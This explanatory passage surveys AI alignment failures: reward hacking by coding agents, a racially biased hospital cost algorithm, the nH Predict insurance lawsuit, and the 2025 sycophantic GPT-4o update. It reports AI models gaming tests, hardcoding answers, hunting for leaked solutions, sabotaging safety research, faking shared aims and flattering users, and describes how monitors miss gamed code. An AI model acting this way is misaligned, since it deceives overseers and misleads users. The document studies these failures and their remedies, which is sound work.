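The damage can also reach outsiders. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on a test.

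### From gamed tests to other misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on its tests. CyberScoop reports that the 21 researchers included staff of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or in invented documents added to its training text. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks could work.

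The model learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in tests unrelated to getting code to pass. It cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged AI safety research, and pretended to share its developers' aims. This emergent misalignment came from a reward rather than from bad example answers.

Rogero reports that RLHF removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a company that tested its coding agent only in conversation could have thought the problem was fixed. The most reliable remedy was inoculation, which here meant telling the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable. The model still gamed them, but this did not lead to other misconduct. By contrast, The Decoder reports that strict instructions against gaming made sabotage and lying more likely. One plausible reason is that a model rewarded for gaming the tests after being told not to also learns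 that disobedience is rewarded.

Other teams have reproduced the test gaming in this result more easily than the other misconduct. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). With hints in the instructions, all four learned to game the tests under most settings, but other misconduct appeared inconsistently. One model trained on invented documents framed a human colleague for a legal violation in 65% of trials, but scored between 2.5% and 5.5% on the other measures the paper lists for it.

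In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on problems with incorrect tests until it gamed nearly all of them. It became more misaligned, while copies trained with the loopholes closed did not. Inoculation kept misalignment close to the level of models that had never learned to game, although Jose and Stastny report that the AISI team had found no measurable benefit from it.

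They also tried to inoculate the model with about 56,000 invented documents that presented gaming as a useful way to find faults. Afterwards the model spoke well of gaming, even when challenged. But once it had learned to game, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their misalignment scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. A developer can't rely on a model's stated opinion of gaming to predict what it will learn from gaming.

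### Did the agents do what they were told?

The agents in ImpossibleBench often ignored a clear written instruction to stop, so their gaming wasn't a case of obeying a badly worded request too literally. That description does fit the CoastRunners boat, which had no concept of a race.

o3 also generally understood what people wanted. After o3 produced the plan for the graphics chip, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. An answer given afterwards is weak evidence of what guided the model beforehand, as with the app that identified the herbicide once Wu's sesame was dead. The reasoning that models write out before they act is better evidence. Rogero reproduces passages of this reasoning from OpenAI models in training. In one, the model writes "Let's hack" after noting that the tests check only the program's return value and proposing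 to skip the real work.

Other evidence is less clear-cut. On some tasks, o3 consistently maintained that its gaming was what the user wanted. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* reports that AISI tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them tried to cheat. Many admitted it when asked, but more than half the time they did not call it wrong.

Still, better understanding would not have been enough, because training rewarded the score regardless of what the model understood. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, in which o3's beliefs about what users wanted conflicted with its beliefs about what the grader would reward. o3 strongly favoured what it believed the grader would reward, and this preference grew as training went on.

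As with the boat, this failure of direct alignment comes from how the developers conveyed the goal. They wanted working software but rewarded passing tests. A better-informed model could have saved the crop in Chuzhou, but more information may only help a coding agent find more ways to pass the tests.

### Clearer instructions, better tests and permission to give up

The easiest remedy is to ask for honest work, but results vary widely. METR tried four additions to the instructions for a task that o3 had planned to game in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking o3 to use only the methods the designer intended raised it to 95%. The other two additions, one of which said that the work would help Alzheimer's research, lowered it to 70%. METR ran each wording 20 times, so that drop amounts to only two runs.

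Zhong and colleagues had more success. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of self-contained problems with contradictory tests when told only to follow the written task and leave the tests alone. With longer instructions to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape the code to pass it, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%, with no significant loss in performance on the original problems. These instructions may have worked better than METR's because they gave the agent an alternative to cheating. On the repair jobs, a similar change only lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

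Zhong and colleagues required agents to keep working for a set number of turns and told them about each failed test. When the agents could instead end the run by asking for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while performance on ordinary problems dropped slightly. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

During training, developers could also reward the agent for stopping, but a reward large enough to discourage gaming could teach it to give up on problems it could sometimes solve. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, a failure earns nothing, and a monitor catches 60% of gamed passes and cancels their reward. Gaming then earns 0.4 points on average, so stopping has to earn more than that. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a problem honestly would average only 0.3 points by trying, so it would learn to stop instead.

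Restricting access to the tests is simpler. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated gaming on the repair jobs but also made the agents worse at honest repairs. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved honest performance. This worked well on Opus 4.1, which mostly gamed by editing tests, but it did not stop hardcoding.

Closing loopholes after training doesn't stop agents from looking for them. Gui gave agents unfamiliar problems in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still tried to find it. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, then the raw files behind that history, then the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code. Gui argues that they learned to do this in training environments that did leak answers. If so, the problem should be fixed in those environments.

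Developers also have to check their example answers for gamed solutions. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on data with as little as 1% gamed solutions taught models the behaviour, which came back in later reinforcement learning. Inoculation almost eliminated it in two small models once the researchers removed the training instruction. But both models had gamed nearly every problem during training, so they had little practice at solving them.

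A second model can also check for gaming. Claude models caught 86–89% of the gamed solutions to ImpossibleBench's self-contained problems, but only 42–65% on the repair jobs. They missed one case because the agent had justified its code as necessary for compatibility with older versions. METR warns that penalising whatever a monitor catches may teach a model to game in ways the monitor misses. It suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then repairing the tests.

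Recent models still differ widely in how often they cheat. IT Brew reports cheating rates of 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. One of CheatBench's developers says that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help. A company choosing a coding agent could run its own check by adding a few deliberately wrong tests to its real ones and counting how often the agent reports them.

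## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

US health providers used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, as its developer had trained it to do, but providers treated the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. The selection was unfair because Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score, as Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

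### How spending came to stand for need

The extra care was a programme that gave patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so providers want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Providers can't measure that benefit directly, because it depends on how the same person would fare with and without the programme. They assumed instead that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Need is also hard to reduce to one number, so the developer trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

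Predicting cost seemed reasonable because sick people cost more on average, insurance claims record the payments, and providers wanted the programmes partly to save money. It was also normal practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

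The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The developer left out race.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial algorithm works. Obermeyer and colleagues had this algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, along with the medical records of patients at a large academic hospital. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

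At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and other measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same score.

Yet the algorithm passed a standard test of fairness called calibration, which asks whether people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whatever their race:

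average outcome (score R, Black patients) = average outcome (score R, White patients)

This roughly holds for spending. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. It does not hold for illness, where the two groups differ widely.

Both results are possible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but insurance doesn't pay for a day off work, a babysitter or a long journey to a clinic, which poverty makes harder to manage. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination by doctors and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a White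 doctor. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit with late treatment.

Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile because they were sicker, and their share above that percentile should have been even higher. Anyone who compared only these two percentages would have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

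### Two patients and a perfect prediction

Suppose a White patient and a Black patient each have five chronic illnesses. The White patient's care will cost $12,000 next year and the Black patient's $10,200. The $1,800 difference is close to the average in the study, but the other numbers are invented. The programme takes everyone with predicted spending above $11,000.

An algorithm that perfectly predicts spending would select the White patient and reject the Black patient. If each additional illness adds $1,800 to a patient's costs, the Black patient would need a sixth illness to get the same score as the White patient.

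A less accurate algorithm would have been fairer here. If its only input were the number of illnesses each patient had, it would predict the average cost of $11,100 for both and select both. A more accurate one also takes into account the Black patient's fewer specialist visits and smaller bills, and correctly lowers the prediction to $10,200. Leaving race out of the data doesn't prevent this, because past spending carries much of the same information, as names and addresses did in Ted's résumé screener.

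The study's data on real patients offer some support for this. Obermeyer and colleagues trained a new cost predictor on the hospital's own patients instead of national data. Only 14.1% of its highest-scoring group were Black, compared with 17.7% for the original algorithm. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different subsets of the data, but tailoring the prediction to the hospital clearly didn't remove the bias.

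If the algorithm had predicted the number of illnesses instead, both patients in the example would have scored five. Better accuracy would then have helped, because it would have removed errors about health.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training two more algorithms in the same way, again without race. One predicted avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The other predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%, using data held back from training:

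| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the algorithm's target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it selected. This group accounted for less of the total spending than the group selected by predicted cost, but for almost as much of the avoidable spending.

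These programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care. A provider that cared only about saving money should therefore have preferred the algorithm trained on avoidable costs, which would also have selected more Black patients. At this hospital, at least, total spending was a poor target even for the provider's financial goal. Much of the unfairness therefore did not come from a conflict between the provider's interests and the patients'.

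The study is better known for its larger estimate that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation, not a retrained algorithm. The researchers replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next pair to be exchanged were equally ill. The procedure never brings in sick White patients from below the line, as a selection based on illness alone would. The 46.5% figure illustrates well how many sicker Black patients the algorithm had ranked too low, but 26.7% is a better guide to what a provider would get by changing the target.

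The developer confirmed the main finding after the researchers contacted it. It repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then trained the algorithm on an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the system. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers had finished their analysis before they approached the company, which did not pay them for the later work.

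In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this began as a failure of direct alignment. Providers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the developer translated that goal into predicting spending. But the patients who lost places had no say in the target. Providers had little reason to notice the problem, because the algorithm did well on the usual measures of accuracy. Need still influenced the target, though spending measured it badly, whereas the rewards for some fertiliser controllers leave out the effects on other people altogether.

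### Doctors who could overrule the score

Doctors reviewed many of the cases using information from patients' records, so the algorithm alone did not decide who joined the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band, keeping each band's enrolment rate the same, the share would have been 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. However, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

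This is a problem for rules that rely on human review. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a 2024 federal rule against using AI as the sole basis for denials, and describes a growing number of state laws that press health insurers to show that AI supports human judgement instead of replacing it. The hospital in the study could have met such a standard. Its doctors could disagree with the score, but a doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot tell that the whole ranking is skewed.

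The federal government also uses such tools. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR has applied AI to some requests for treatment in six states under traditional Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, says that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that denial rates are inappropriately high, and sued in March for records of the system's design and performance. Those records would be more useful if they showed what each vendor's system predicts and whether patients with the same score are equally healthy.

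### nH Predict and the length of a stay

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, a large US health insurer, concerns another predictive algorithm, used in Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which some older Americans get their Medicare benefits. After a hospital stay, a member may need weeks of care in a nursing facility. The algorithm, nH Predict, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how much care the patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth used the estimate in place of doctors' judgement to decide when to stop paying.

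An accurate estimate could do harm if an insurer used it to decide when to stop paying. Suppose five similar patients need 10, 14, 16, 20 and 30 days in a facility. The average is 18 days, so an algorithm that predicts 18 for each is right on average. If the insurer stops paying on day 18, the last two patients lose 2 and 12 days of care they need, while the other three go home before then anyway. The average stay falls to 15.2 days. If the developer retrained the algorithm on those shortened stays, it would learn to predict about 15 days for the next patients. As with spending, the data would show the care patients received, not the care they needed.

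Whether anything like this happened is in dispute. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, summarizes the complaint's account of his case. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for his care for nearly a year until he died.

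The plaintiffs also allege that employees had to follow nH Predict or risk losing their jobs. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that internal documents set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a 20-day stay, that is less than five hours, so the forecast would in practice work as a limit.

The evidence doesn't support the 90% error rate that news reports often attribute to nH Predict. It comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered notes that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals and 1.8 reversals, which provide almost no information about the other 998. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and a reversal doesn't show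 that an algorithm made the original decision. The figure is still a reason to examine the denials that nobody appealed.

UnitedHealth denies the allegations. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps patients and care teams plan. It says its care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) can approve coverage but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that a stay is medically necessary, the company says, a doctor reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that coverage decisions follow CMS criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage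 denial case*).

Parts of both accounts could be true. A doctor might sign every denial, while the predicted date determines which cases coordinators send to a doctor. The prediction's effect would then depend on how UnitedHealth judged its coordinators and how independently the doctors worked.

No court has yet decided what nH Predict did. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, as courts do at that stage, and decided only whether the case could continue. Federal Medicare law blocked five of the seven claims. The two that survived rest on UnitedHealth's contracts, which say that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The remaining case is therefore about whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, not directly about whether nH Predict is accurate or fair. In *Plaintiffs'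 Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members also overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the promised reviews.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the aims and use of nH Predict, the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, and the pay and performance reviews of its care coordinators. These could show whether coordinators were under pressure to match the predictions. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth began managing this care at the same time, so its staff and procedures could have caused the rise as easily as the algorithm.

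UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the algorithm's source code, rules or data, so the trial may never show whether the predictions were based on stays that an insurer had already cut short.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, maintains the company's denials and opposes treating the case as a class action. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to let them represent other members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit in Kentucky.

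## The ChatGPT update that was tuned to please, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Four days later, OpenAI was withdrawing it because the model had become too eager to please. Unlike the patients scored by the hospital algorithm, who had no say in what it predicted, ChatGPT's users had helped set this model's target by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under its answers.

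The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they liked to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user quoted a reply that ended "You are divine and chosen" and called this manipulation. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

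### Changes that looked harmless separately

OpenAI tunes ChatGPT's models with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec, and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and brought in fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

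An example with invented numbers shows how separate tests can miss this. Suppose the main reward puts a candid answer 0.5 points ahead of a flattering one, and three changes each move the comparison 0.2 points towards flattery. The candid answer still leads by 0.3 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 after all three. If the two answers were equally likely at the start and the RLHF penalty is β = 0.1, the ideal solution makes the candid answer 20 times as likely as the flattering one with one change, but the flattering answer 2.7 times as likely as the candid one with all three.

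OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on the cause. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, from 2 May, it blamed several changes and said that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Neither account gives the reward weights or compares versions with one change removed, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

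### Good results and uneasy testers

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the automated tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users.

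Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the model and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers help anyone. The hospital algorithm likewise passed its usual tests because they measured what it had been trained to do. The uneasy testers were applying a different standard, so their opinion deserved more weight than such a small group would usually get.

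By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first account of the problem, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several personalities. It later promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when trial results are good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

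### Why approval and benefit come apart

People usually approve of answers that help them, so some training on approval should make a model more useful. But approval also depends on things that please without helping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a simple case in which the score is the true benefit plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed. If training selects answers for a high score, then on average

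gain in benefit = gain in score × Var(benefit) / (Var(benefit) + Var(error))

If benefit and error vary equally, half of every gain in score is a gain in benefit. This is wasteful but harmless, because a higher score still brings more benefit. Benefit falls only if something else happens, such as the model pleasing the user at the expense of helping them. Once a model has run out of ways to make a reply about a business plan more useful, it can still raise its score by adding praise and leaving out the warning that the plan will lose money.

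Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured such a fall. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. They used this model to judge 100,000 pairs of answers, then used those judgments to train and check smaller reward models. They then tuned language models to score well on the smaller ones. The scores from the small reward models kept rising, while those from the large one rose and then fell.

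They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by the average of log(π/π₀) over its answers, which is the quantity that the RLHF penalty limits. Its name is the KL divergence. If d is its square root, the true score under reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting model's average score counts as zero. The constant α sets the early gains and β sets how fast they erode (this is not the β of the RLHF penalty). To find the peak, set the slope to zero:

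α − β − β log d = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, chosen for illustration, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5:

| d | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.2 |

Beyond d = 12.2, the tuned model is worse than the one it started from. The peak comes after a fairly small change. A divergence of 20 over a 200-token answer is 0.1 per token, so tuning has made each token only about 10% more likely on average.

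Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the true score. In the formula, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak in the true score from a divergence of 20 to 106, so a modest improvement in the reward model allows much more tuning. Penalizing divergence only stopped the model earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Later work supports the basic pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that use no separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. The effect of preference data size is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data without finding an explicit law.

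These experiments measure the gap between a reward model and the rater it imitates. With ChatGPT, there was also a gap between what users approved of and what was good for them. A more accurate reward model wouldn't close that gap, because it would also be better at predicting the thumbs-up that people give to flattery.

### Sycophancy before any preference training

Training on people's preferences can't be the only cause of sycophancy, though it is the usual explanation. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, the models were on average already as sycophantic as the finished versions. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

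One of the largest later increases in agreement with users came from training with rewards on tasks that a program can check. The model OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training, and 93.5% of the time after this further training.

These results don't contradict OpenAI's account. The three models are small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and their developers did not train them on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from hundreds of millions of users. A new reward can still make a mildly sycophantic model much more sycophantic. But removing that reward won't make the model candid if the example answers it was trained on were already flattering. Yang and colleagues therefore place more of the responsibility on developers, who choose those examples, than on users' tastes.

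A developer could also cause sycophancy by training a model for a harmless trait such as warmth. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper whose title states that training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

### Flattering advice about a quarrel

OpenAI's accounts of the update include no measurements of its effect on users. The best evidence on how such behaviour affects people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first compared how often 11 models and human advisers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. In one case described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply said that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention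 to clean up "commendable".

Overall, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On general advice questions, people endorsed 39% of the actions, and the models' rate was 48% higher. In the researchers' chart, the 48% seems to mean percentage points, which would put the models' rate at about 87%. If it is a relative increase, their rate was about 58%.

The models also cleared the user in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. This figure is harder to interpret because, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the models had to choose between two verdicts, so guessing would also have cleared about half the writers. The models may have been flattering the writers or judging badly. Yang and colleagues used a test that helps to distinguish these explanations. It presents the same quarrel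 from each side, and a model that clears both tellers is siding with whoever asks.

A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying about when documents were sent or faking a supervisor's signature. Among replies that clearly took a side, the models endorsed the statements 47% of the time on average. The typical model gave about 1,400 such replies. Cheng and colleagues report the same pattern when they include the less explicit replies.

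They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. These are the differences between people who got endorsement and people who got criticism:

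| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, first experiment | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dilemma, second experiment | +43% | −21% |
| Their own quarrel | +25% | −10% |

In the third experiment, willingness fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. This effect is modest, but it came from one conversation of eight exchanges. Participants also wrote messages to the other person, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement. Whether the tone was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to these judgements. Neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI, so labelling AI replies probably wouldn't protect them.

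Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as endorsement. Some of the difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. For the third experiment, the researchers chose ambiguous quarrels and had no independent judgement of who was at fault, so some of the people who became more willing to apologise may not have owed an apology. The imagined dilemmas are better evidence that flattery leads people to the wrong conclusion. The real quarrels show that an AI's attitude can influence how people see their own lives.

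Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". A developer who rewarded models for these ratings would favour the model that left people less willing to apologise. Some of the harm would fall on the other person in the quarrel, who never used the chatbot.

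*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply in *Science*, accepts that the experiments establish cause and effect, and calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of rewards based on users' preferences. The first point seems right, but the second is too simple given Yang and colleagues' results. Also, the version of GPT-4o that Cheng and colleagues tested dated from November 2024, so the model already tended to endorse users before the April update.

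### Measurements of 2026 models

Newer models still give in to users who keep arguing. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user with a mistaken belief, for example that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The simulated user found a new argument for each turn, up to 25 turns. In a second set of conversations, the belief was a stereotype. The table gives the share of 100 conversations in which the tested model had come to assert the user's belief as true:

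| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

For each model, the figures for false facts include two to eight conversations in which its first answer was already wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, which may have helped its own score, though a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Few users would argue for 25 turns, so the results after five turns are probably closer to ordinary use.

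Most of these failures aren't explained by a lack of knowledge. Tang and colleagues analysed cases where a model gave in and its reasoning could be read. In 50–89% of them, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to correct it, but the reply left the correction out. A lookup could have saved Wu's sesame, but that kind of check would not help when a model already has the right answer and leaves it out of its reply.

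Sycophancy does not fall steadily from one model generation to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) relays results from Anthropic's own audit, in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, slightly better than Opus 5 at 1.77. The audit measures unprompted praise, agreement or apology, so a model could do well on it and still give in during a long argument.

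### The paternalism objection

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model that its trial users had liked. One objection is that the withdrawal was paternalistic. Adults may prefer an encouraging adviser to a strict one, just as they may prefer encouraging friends, and a company knows very little about the lives of the people whose preferences it overrides. In Gabriel's terms, a thumbs-up is a revealed preference, and OpenAI replaced that preference with its own view of users' interests.

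Many users made a similar complaint in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. Yang and colleagues describe a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o. They also mention lawsuits against OpenAI after cases of delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide that people linked to sycophancy.

The protests show that some people valued GPT-4o, but they may have missed its tone, its familiarity or the way it fitted into their work rather than its flattery. OpenAI had also withdrawn the flattering April update long before the protests, so they were defending a different version. Protesters, like users who give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, are not a representative sample of users.

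The main reply to the objection is that people can want to be corrected even if they don't enjoy it. Someone who asks whether a business plan will work wants to know, but may still give a thumbs-down to bad news. Cheng and colleagues argue that the purpose of seeking advice is to get a view that challenges one's own. Their participants often thought they were getting such a view, so their ratings don't show that they would knowingly choose a flatterer. The preprint suggests that preferences may shift once people notice the sycophancy, just as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

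This reply has a weakness, because "you would thank me if you knew better" can justify almost any interference. The reply is most convincing when the model states a fact, such as that a plan will lose money, and leaves the decision to the user. OpenAI's current Model Spec takes roughly this position in its example of the angry email. The reply is less convincing for a quarrel, where the model has only one side's account and may know no better than the user who is at fault.

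OpenAI's promise to let users choose a personality partly addresses the objection. A user can reasonably ask for a gentle tone, or for encouragement before an exam. But tone is separate from content, so a user who picks a supportive personality hasn't asked for false answers to questions about, for example, a tax return.

### Telling a wish from an interest

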